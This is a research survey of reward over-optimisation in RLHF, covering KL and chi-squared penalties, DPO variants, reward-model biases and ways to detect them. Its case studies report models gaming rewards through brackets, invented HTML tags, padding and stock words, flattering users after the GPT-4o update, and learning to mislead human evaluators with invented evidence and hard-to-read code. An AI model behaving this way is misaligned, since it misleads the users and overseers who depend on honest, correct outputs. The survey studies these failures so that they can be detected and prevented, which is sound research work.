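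The proof shows that such policies exist, but training would still have to find one. In the first row, the reference model writes a suitable response once in a million attempts. Each training run in *Focal Reward* (2026), which optimises policies against rubrics, generates only about 256,000 responses. A policy could still learn to write suitable responses gradually if intermediate responses also scored well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

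Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, in addition to the ordinary responses described earlier. The scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia looked like a bell curve. The scores from Starling 7B-alpha were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

They also used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and it was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so others could score much higher.

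A bounded score, such as a judge's mark out of 5, can't produce this kind of failure, but it can still be wrong in ways that a policy exploits. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty improves quality without limit. They suspect that over-optimisation occurs in practice because errors and quality are linked, and the penalty may not solve that problem.

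### Over-optimisation in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO also over-optimises, even though its loss includes the reference model and it uses no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

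For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak constraint, the models performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted them about as well.

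Part of the explanation may be that DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between the two responses widens. If the same response always wins, the loss favours widening the gap without limit. IPO's loss is instead lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. IPO reached lower KL divergences for the same β and over-optimised less. But SLiC's loss also stops favouring a wider gap beyond a fixed point, and SLiC performed much like DPO, so this can't be the whole explanation.

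Rafailov and colleagues also argue that these methods leave the policy under-constrained. The loss compares only the two responses in each training pair, so it doesn't directly control the probabilities of other responses. A policy can achieve a low loss while moving probability to responses no rater has seen.

Length might explain the over-optimisation, because DPO tends to exaggerate a preference for long answers. The researchers added a correction for length when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but win rates still rose and then fell. The correction may have made over-optimisation worse. At low KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the model trained without the correction.

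A tight limit on KL divergence made some models' implicit rewards follow response length more closely, and smaller models showed the same tendency. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest features that distinguish winning responses. If so, a strong KL penalty could reduce the total change in the policy but increase the share of that change that goes towards a superficial feature such as length.

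### Penalising the probability ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the problem is how KL divergence measures distance. Suppose a reward model overrates one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses by 5 points and is otherwise perfect. Its mean squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.0025. A policy that always writes the overrated response has an average error of 5, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats.

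KL divergence understates the danger because it uses the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, which is 10,000 in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most

√(average probability ratio × mean squared error on the reference model's responses).

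Here that gives √(10,000 × 0.0025) = 5, which is the actual error. Chi-squared divergence is also large for the policies in the heavy-tailed example. Their average probability ratios are about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would grow from row to row while the KL penalty shrinks.

The choice of penalty strongly affects the policy that training aims for. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty weight β is 0.05, a KL penalty allows a response to become up to about exp(20), or 485 million, times as likely as under the reference model. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces that limit to roughly 1 + 1/0.05 = 21.

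Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. They replace the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. Making a response 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model raises its implicit reward by 4.6β in DPO but by about 104β in χPO, so a much smaller change in probability is enough to fit the same preference.

"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" illustrates the benefit of χPO over DPO with a reference model that gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. With 1,000 comparisons, two rare answers each have a 1 in 2,000 chance, and one is worth 1 while the other is worth nothing. The rest of the time, the model gives a bad answer, also worth nothing. In about one dataset in seven, neither rare answer appears, so the reward model may score the worthless one highly instead of the good one. With β at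 0.05, the formulas imply that DPO would then give the worthless rare answer 96% of the time, and χPO about 0.5%. Raising β to 0.1 would lower DPO's figure to 13%, but would also reduce its gains when the reward model is right.

χPO guarantees that, with n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the learned policy's true reward falls short of any alternative policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the alternative's average probability ratio. So χPO can compete with any policy that the data covers reasonably well. DPO's performance can depend on how well the data covers every policy it might learn, including bad ones.

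The guarantee has important limits. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that developers don't know. It also assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and defines true reward as whatever those choices imply. Any undeserved credit that raters give to predictable text therefore counts as true reward.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the model's summaries over a baseline.

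| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

When each method is at its best setting, the difference between them is too small to be reliable. χPO mainly reduces the damage from a poor choice of β or too much training, though its win rate also fell after four passes with β at 0.05. Huang and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and results from one small model on one task are little evidence about large assistants.

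### Who still uses a KL penalty?

Current practice depends largely on where the reward comes from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, distinguishes rewards that a program computes from those that a trained model estimates. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run tests on code. A correct answer is still correct in wording the reference model would never use, so moving away from that model doesn't make the check less accurate.

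Several open projects with program-checked rewards have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that training a model to reason at length can take it far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing the penalty didn't make training unstable, and *Olmo 3* (2025) adds that it didn't cause over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because two GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model.

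Projects with learned rewards are more likely to keep the penalty. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a β of 0.01 specifically to reduce the effect of bias in its reward model, and *Focal Reward* uses 0.001 with rubric scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage from a bad proxy without fixing the proxy. Much less is known about the leading companies' methods because they rarely publish such details.

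Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the penalty's effects across three kinds of reward. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on chat, scored by a reward model, and on school maths problems, scored by either a language model judge or a program. Chat results are win rates against reference responses, and maths results are accuracy on test problems.

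| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty for moving away from the reference model helped in all five comparisons where the reward came from a learned model or a judge, but not when it came from a program. The judge was given the correct answer and scored responses from 1 to 5, yet policies trained without the penalty still learned to get undeserved high scores by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

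The chat results also suggest that a penalty can do more than early stopping does. Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early, based on win rates during training, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 points. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found, perhaps because the newer experiments used an algorithm without PPO's built-in limit on each update. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the chat results, so the gains may partly reflect its biases.

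Program-checked rewards also have problems. When the researchers trained a model on harder maths without a penalty, its accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest group kept improving slightly. Since every correct answer earned the same reward, the model could keep improving on easier questions while getting worse at hard ones.

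Some disappointing results with KL penalties may come from how developers calculate them. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts a sample-based estimate of the divergence directly into the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that this pushes the model's weights in a systematically wrong direction. In its tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, versions without this bias always did better. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a different limitation. Raising the penalty coefficient β sharply reduces the usual KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses, but has much less effect on the divergence that averages over the reference model's responses. A policy can therefore stop giving many of the reference model's answers while the usual KL divergence stays low.

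Ackermann and colleagues also tried periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty lets the policy move away from the original reference in stages. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model. Three of the four models they tested improved, and the fourth changed little.

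In theory, several such stages have the same ideal outcome as one run with a weaker penalty, because each stage multiplies the odds by another exp(score gap/β). Yet no fixed penalty strength matched the staged version in tests on the Pythia model, so its advantage must come from the path that training takes. The proxy became more accurate late in each stage, as the policy settled where small changes to its weights had little effect on the reward. Training that directly encouraged the policy to settle in such regions, without a reference model, beat the ordinary KL penalty in all seven settings in the table.

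## Is a taste for familiar text what over-optimisation exploits?

The evidence suggests that over-optimisation doesn't usually exploit a bias towards familiar text. Reward models also overrate formatting, jargon, vague claims, confident wording and agreement with the user, and heavily optimised text is often strange as well as repetitive. A bias towards predictable text can narrow a policy's output, but it also lowers the score of nonsense, which limits some of the worst failures. The evidence is indirect, because the studies that describe heavily optimised text didn't measure how predictable it was.

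### How one bias can both narrow and restrain

Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus α times the average log-likelihood per token, as in the HelpSteer regression, and that the base model and the reference model are similar. For responses of T tokens, the penalised reward is then

average true quality + (β + α/T) × (average reference log-likelihood) + β × entropy.

Typicality bias adds weight to the reference log-likelihood but not to the entropy, so it sharpens the policy, most strongly for short answers.

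A policy can't gain much from this bias, because log-likelihood can't rise above zero. With α at 0.57, a response that averages −1 nat per token would gain only 0.57 points even if it became completely predictable. Gibberish that averages −8 nats per token would score 4 points less than that response, so the bias penalises nonsense much more than it rewards blandness. When β is small, even 0.57 points is enough to change which response wins. Other errors have no such ceiling. For example, a reward model that has learned that longer is better might keep adding points as responses get longer.

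A penalty for nonsense can greatly reduce how often the policy writes it. Suppose a reward model scores a nonsense response 2 points above an ordinary one, and the reference model would write it once in ten billion responses. With β at 0.05, the target policy writes it practically every time, because the 2-point advantage multiplies its odds against the ordinary response by exp(2/0.05), or about 2 × 10^17. If a preference for predictable text lowered the nonsense response's score by 1 point, the policy would write it only about 5% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example without the typicality term. Its reward tracks quality on ordinary text, but strong optimisation still picks a rare, bad response that triggers the spurious part of the reward.

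A reward model's penalty on improbable text is an unreliable restraint, since it may not extend to every kind of nonsense. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) that a top-ranked reward model gave random gibberish low scores but scored optimised gibberish above good answers.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether it has moved towards familiar or strange text. A policy that always gives the same response has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats if the reference model gives that response a probability of 0.5, and about 23 nats if the probability is one in ten billion. The less likely response could be an ordinary 23-token sentence with an average log-likelihood of −1 nat per token, or five tokens of junk averaging −4.6. The average log-likelihood per token under the reference model distinguishes these cases,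 because it rises if the policy moves towards familiar text and falls if it drifts into strange text.

### What else reward models overrate

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to increase that feature. It then rewrote each result back into a plainer version, so that both versions in a pair carried any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

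The four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, disagreement exceeded 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

In the list comparisons, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The models and people disagreed on only about 13 to 15% of pairs, but two judges who each favoured lists that often would disagree on only 19% even if they chose independently. For sycophancy, the reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with people on about 41% of pairs. General-purpose language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85% of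 the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A general taste for predictable text doesn't fit these results well, because the reward models overrated both vague answers and jargon-heavy ones. A vague answer, such as one saying that exercise "supports health", is probably easy for a language model to predict, but the jargon version of the same answer, which mentions "adipocyte lipolysis", probably isn't, at least at its rarer words. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure the likelihood of their pairs, but they published the data, so anyone with a base model could measure it.

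Small imbalances in the preference data may be enough to produce such errors. In a sample of the training data where only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 72,000 comparisons with no bold text, and it preferred the bold version of otherwise identical responses 57.5% of the time. When they added about 500 comparisons in which bold text won, equal to 0.7% of the data, this rose to 88%. The same share of list examples raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

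*From Lists to Emojis* also tested existing preference models on pairs that differed in only one pattern. The table shows how often each model chose the version with the pattern, where 50% means no preference.

| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 59.5% |
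| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 30.5% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the much lower 59% win rate for the more typical response in HelpSteer. If two responses differ only in bold text, a bonus of 0.01 points is enough to decide every pair. The HelpSteer responses differed in many other ways that could outweigh their typicality. The table therefore shows how consistently models favour a pattern, not how many points they give it.

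### Length, confidence and agreement

Fein and colleagues tested reward models for length bias on school maths problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and a correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

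The oldest of the five reward models, built on DeBERTa, chose ordinary correct answers no more often than chance, but often chose correct answers that were padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A policy trained against one of these models could learn to leave out useful explanation.

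It isn't clear whether length or familiarity matters more in newer reward models. Across responses to many different prompts, length had a correlation of 0.61 with the DeBERTa model's scores and 0.27 with those of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. The average correlation for familiarity with a particular language model's style was only about 0.1. These figures suggest that length matters much more, but when Fein and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, the average size of the length correlation also fell to about 0.1. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for familiarity.

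A correlation can also have the opposite sign to the feature's own effect on the score. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores rise with length across a varied benchmark, presumably because good answers there are often longer. Yet newer models like it can score padded answers lower when correctness is held fixed. A positive correlation between reward and familiarity could be misleading in the same way.

Confidence has a clearer effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one stated directly, though a developer would want them to prefer the hedged one. A preference for predictable text probably doesn't explain this, because the hedge is a stock phrase whose later words are easy to predict.

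To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The reward models switched to agreeing with the user on 24% to 63% of these questions. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, reached 58%.

Familiarity could plausibly contribute to sycophancy in reward models. Once the user has written an answer, a language model assigns that answer a higher probability simply because it has already appeared. A reward model that favours text that is likely given the prompt would then seem to favour agreement. Researchers could test this by having the user mention the wrong answer without endorsing it, for example by saying that a friend ruled it out. If the reward model still chose that answer more often than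 when it wasn't mentioned, repetition would be part of the cause.

### What heavily optimised text looks like

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two open-ended tasks, writing short stories and replying as a counsellor. The story reward model had learned from human preferences, and the counselling one from clinical psychologists' judgements. When the reward model's score was the only reward, it kept rising for 200 steps, while scores on a separate benchmark for each task rose and then fell. Story scores fell from a peak of 58.9 out of 100 to 54.8, and counselling scores from a peak of 3.69 out of 6 to 3.37. Language models judged both benchmarks, although two further judges confirmed the counselling decline.

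In parallel runs, Baldo and colleagues had another language model read samples of the policy's responses and describe bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. The policy lost points for these habits, a remedy discussed later. The table sorts some of these habits, along with patterns from the runs without penalties, by whether they would be predictable to an ordinary language model. The sorting is a judgement based on the descriptions, since the researchers didn't measure likelihood.

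| Pattern | Probably predictable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% of counselling replies open with "Okay" | Yes | It is a common opening |
| Stories end with several paragraphs of sentimental summary | Yes | It is a cliché that restates earlier text |
| A line from the prompt recurs as a refrain | Yes | Repeated text is easy to predict |
| A villain or sceptic gives in after a short speech | Yes | It is a stock plot turn |
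| Characters exchange pseudo-profound lines that contradict each other | Partly | The words are common but the sense is not |
| Stories run far past their natural ending | Unclear | Predictability depends on what fills the space |
| Almost every story contains "galactic", whatever the prompt | No | Most prompts give no reason to expect it |
| Broken phrases and stray Chinese characters appear mid-sentence | No | They are close to random |

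One pseudo-profound exchange begins with a character saying "I want to die" and another answering "You are dead." The garbled fragments include "jerk显瘦 backs", where the Chinese characters mean roughly "slimming". These fragments appear in the language model's report for step 15, so strange text appeared early in training, not only after the policy had moved very far.

About half the patterns in the table look familiar, but the true share is probably lower. The language model that compiled the list was told that formulaic openings, templated structure and excessive length were typical things to find, so it was likely to report more of them. Even the familiar patterns don't show that the reward model favours familiarity, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already writes. A common opening with a small undeserved bonus will therefore spread sooner than a rare one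 with a large bonus. The Llama model in *From Lists to Emojis* already used bold text and lists heavily, and preference training increased both even with a reward model that had almost no preference for lists.

When Baldo and colleagues retrained the counselling reward model on examples of the habits they had found, the policy developed mostly different habits. If a single preference for predictable text had caused the original habits, similar ones should have kept appearing.

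### Strange words that become familiar

The trained policy writes "galactic" in almost every story, although the model it started from would rarely have used the word. Training against the reward model has made the word highly predictable to the policy. Someone who saw only the finished policy might wrongly conclude that the reward model favoured text that was already familiar.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of the same thing happening in a leading company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward was higher for responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for responses to the same task without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7%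 of the mentions of "goblin".

The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks this was partly because it reused model-written responses as fine-tuning data, so later models learned to mention goblins as part of their ordinary style. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. If the reference model for the next round of training already writes about goblins, a KL penalty would no longer help, because it would discourage the new model from moving away from the habit.

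Characters' names in AI fiction may have a similar history. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 language models, some generated using several methods for making names more varied. Without those methods, two characters drawn at random had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, and common names included Elara and Elias. They cite human typicality bias as a cause of such repetition but don't test it. Typicality bias doesn't explain Elara well, because the name is far more common in AI fiction than in human writing, and raters who liked familiar names should have pushed models towards Emma or John. The paper also cites work that traced one model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, which is a more direct explanation.

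### When people approve of worse answers

Policies can also exploit people's judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

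Training made people approve the outputs more often but barely improved correctness. The last two columns show how often people approved wrong outputs on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
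| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were as careful after the model was trained as before. They used the full 3 minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after training. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so imperfections in the reward caused most of the problem.

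When answering the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other. Consistent arguments are probably more predictable, so a preference for fluent text could have contributed to this change.

A taste for familiar text can't explain the programming result, because the reward there depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, not on familiar wording. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on simple tests of their own, which the programs usually passed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a related gap for process reward models, which score a chain of reasoning step by step. Policies earned near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part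 of the gain in score came from stylistic shortcuts.

The best-known case from a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had at first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

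Most of OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. Those users' approval was a poor way to detect the problem because the same kind of signal had helped to cause it.

People can give a thumbs-up because they like being agreed with, so the users' ratings can explain the failure without any preference for predictable wording. The updated model's text may well have been predictable too, since flattery often uses stock phrases. OpenAI hasn't published data that would separate the two explanations.

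### When familiarity does matter

A reward model's preference for familiar text is most likely to lower quality when the policy's responses are already about as predictable as people like. Crowdworkers' ratings of GPT-2's continuations rose with likelihood and then fell. A reward model that had learned only the rising part would keep pushing a policy past the peak, towards repetition and generic advice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model concentrates its probability on a few "safe" but unhelpful responses, and distinguishes it from exploiting an explicit reward model.

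Under a strong KL penalty, the policy can mainly exploit the reward model's errors on common text, so its bad habits will tend to look familiar whatever the reward model's errors are. A reward model's preference for predictable text is most useful when the penalty is weak or absent, because little else then discourages nonsense.

Other errors probably dominate when the policy can easily change a feature and the reward keeps rising with it, as sometimes happens with length, or when raters reward something other than the wording, such as agreement. The GPT-4o update and the misleading programs both look more like these cases than like exploitation of a preference for familiar text.

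Researchers could test whether over-optimisation exploits a preference for familiar text by scoring responses from successive training checkpoints with a base model from another family. If so, average log-likelihood per token should keep rising after true quality has peaked, and the responses that gained the most undeserved reward should be the most predictable for their length. If log-likelihood falls as quality falls, the policy is exploiting something else. Log-likelihood would almost certainly fall for Stiennon and colleagues' "stubbornly postponees" summaries, but it might rise for Baldo and colleagues' counselling replies because they use so many stock openings.

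## How can these errors be detected before and during training?

Before training a policy against a reward model, developers can find many of the model's errors by changing one feature of a response and measuring the effect on its score. During training, the most reliable check is to compare the reward with new ratings from people or a stronger model. Either check could reveal a preference for predictable text, but researchers have mostly used them to look for other errors.

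### What benchmarks miss

The usual first check is a benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two fixed responses higher. But reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B with InfoRM, a design meant to ignore irrelevant features. The ordinary model ranked 74.7% of new helpfulness comparisons correctly, and InfoRM 74.4%. The researchers then trained a policy against each, without a KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's responses in 71% of comparisons and the other policy's in 13%. Accuracy on fixed responses evidently didn't predict how each reward model would score the text its policy learned to write.

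A high benchmark score is also weak evidence that a reward model is unbiased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compared 24 models' RewardBench scores with their results on social tests. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions of safety, morality and ethics, and 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes. For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The correlation for race came largely from differences between families of base models, as we might expect if reward models inherit some biases from pretraining.

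Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. One Skywork reward model chose a stereotypical sentence over an anti-stereotypical one 51% of the time overall, but 64% of the time for gender and 40% for religion. A reward model could similarly favour predictable answers when users ask for advice and unusual ones when they ask for stories, and look neutral on average.

### Counterfactual pairs and automated search

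A counterfactual pair is two responses to the same prompt that differ in only one attribute, such as bold text, so that attribute must cause any gap in their scores. The tests of jargon, vagueness and formatting described earlier use such pairs, but they can only find errors that researchers already suspect.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search for suspects. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. For each of 20 topics, the search works as follows:

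1. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads them and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. A rewriting model adds each attribute to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The program measures how this affects the reward and the judge's choices.
3. The program keeps the most promising attributes, and a language model writes four variations of each. Testing and variation continue for five rounds.
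4. The researchers test the survivors on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies, so that one rewriter's habits are less likely to explain the result.

The search found that Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, often gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. It reached this attribute from an incorrect guess that the model rewarded spelling mistakes. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40, but a later variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91.

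The search also found that the reward model favoured made-up quotations from officials when users asked about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then added specific invented details to answers. The details raised the score by 2.5 on average, which corresponds to a 93% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge chose the version with them only 16% of the time.

A search through hundreds of attributes will turn up some that look like biases by chance. After the validation tests and a manual check, 17 candidates remained, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, only 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects on both the reward and the judge's choices. Some of the other seven may be real biases too weak to pass a strict threshold. Even a confirmed bias may never affect a policy. For example, none of the ordinary answers contained triple spaces,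 so reinforcement learning might never sample and reinforce them.

The method also can't find biases that its judge, Claude, shares with the reward model. If Claude favours predictable wording as much as the reward model does, the method won't count this as a bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human preferences instead. It keeps a candidate attribute only if the reward model ranked the original pair differently from a person and the attribute passes a counterfactual test in both directions. This also guards against false positives, although a single person's choice is noisy.

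Such a search would have difficulty finding a bias towards typicality in any case. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases, the search found them most easily if some sampled responses had the relevant attribute and others didn't. But every response is predictable to some degree, and a language model given only a few examples may miss small differences in predictability.

### A test for typicality bias

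*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) offers a useful template from research on image generation. It tests whether automatic scores favour typical-looking images over correct ones. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect one shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. The researchers made 45,400 such pairs, checked that the two sets had nearly equal visual quality, and collected human choices on 900 pairs. Many automatic scores often favoured the typical but wrong image, and people did so less often.

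Pairs like these show whether a bias is strong enough to override correctness. Measuring typicality bias itself requires pairs of equal quality. Such a test for reward models could be built in four steps.

**Researchers would make matched pairs.** Several language models would reword each answer twice, once predictably and once less predictably, keeping the content and length the same. Rewording both versions evens out any side effects of rewording, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. People would then rate each version's correctness, clarity and completeness, and the researchers would discard pairs with unequal ratings. They would probably discard many, because Nik Khah and Bahreini's less predictable stories were often incoherent.

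Each version's typicality would be its plain average log-likelihood given the prompt, computed with several base models from outside the reward model's family. This test would not use the panel-relative measure used to study familiarity.

**Control for length.** Small differences in length will remain, so the analysis should include them:

score gap = b × (gap in typicality) + c × (gap in length).

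*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, so the measure does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens. The analysis should use the size of the score gap as well as which version wins, since a tiny bonus can decide every closely matched pair.

**Researchers can ask people to judge the same pairs.** Fitting the same equation to the log-odds of people's choices gives a human value of b. To make it comparable with the reward model's b, the researchers would first rescale the reward so that differences in reward predict people's choices on ordinary pairs. Suppose b is then 0.5 for the reward model and 0.2 for people. A difference of 0.5 nats per token would add 0.15 more to the reward model's log-odds than to people's, enough to turn an even choice into a 54% preference.

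Collecting human choices would be the most expensive part. An 80% chance of detecting a 53% preference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2,200 independent choices, while a 57% preference would require only about 400.

The test also needs some pairs in which one version is nonsense, because a reward model could appear free of typicality bias if its scores barely change when text stops making sense. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes more than the four other models examined closely, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one 56% of the time. This preference disappeared when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, so researchers should also vary the prompt format.

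Existing studies each include some of these parts:

| Study | Quality matched? | Likelihood measure | Length control | Human choices on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer regression | Correctness only | Two base models | Per-token average only | Yes, but no reward model |
| Fein and colleagues' familiarity test | No | Ten models, relative to one another | Per-byte average only | Not compared |
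| Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten answers | Partly, through rewriting | None | Length tested as a separate feature | Yes |
| Awuni and colleagues' judge comparisons | Average strength of each model family | The judge's own | Yes | No |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini's story judgements | No | One base model | Yes | No |

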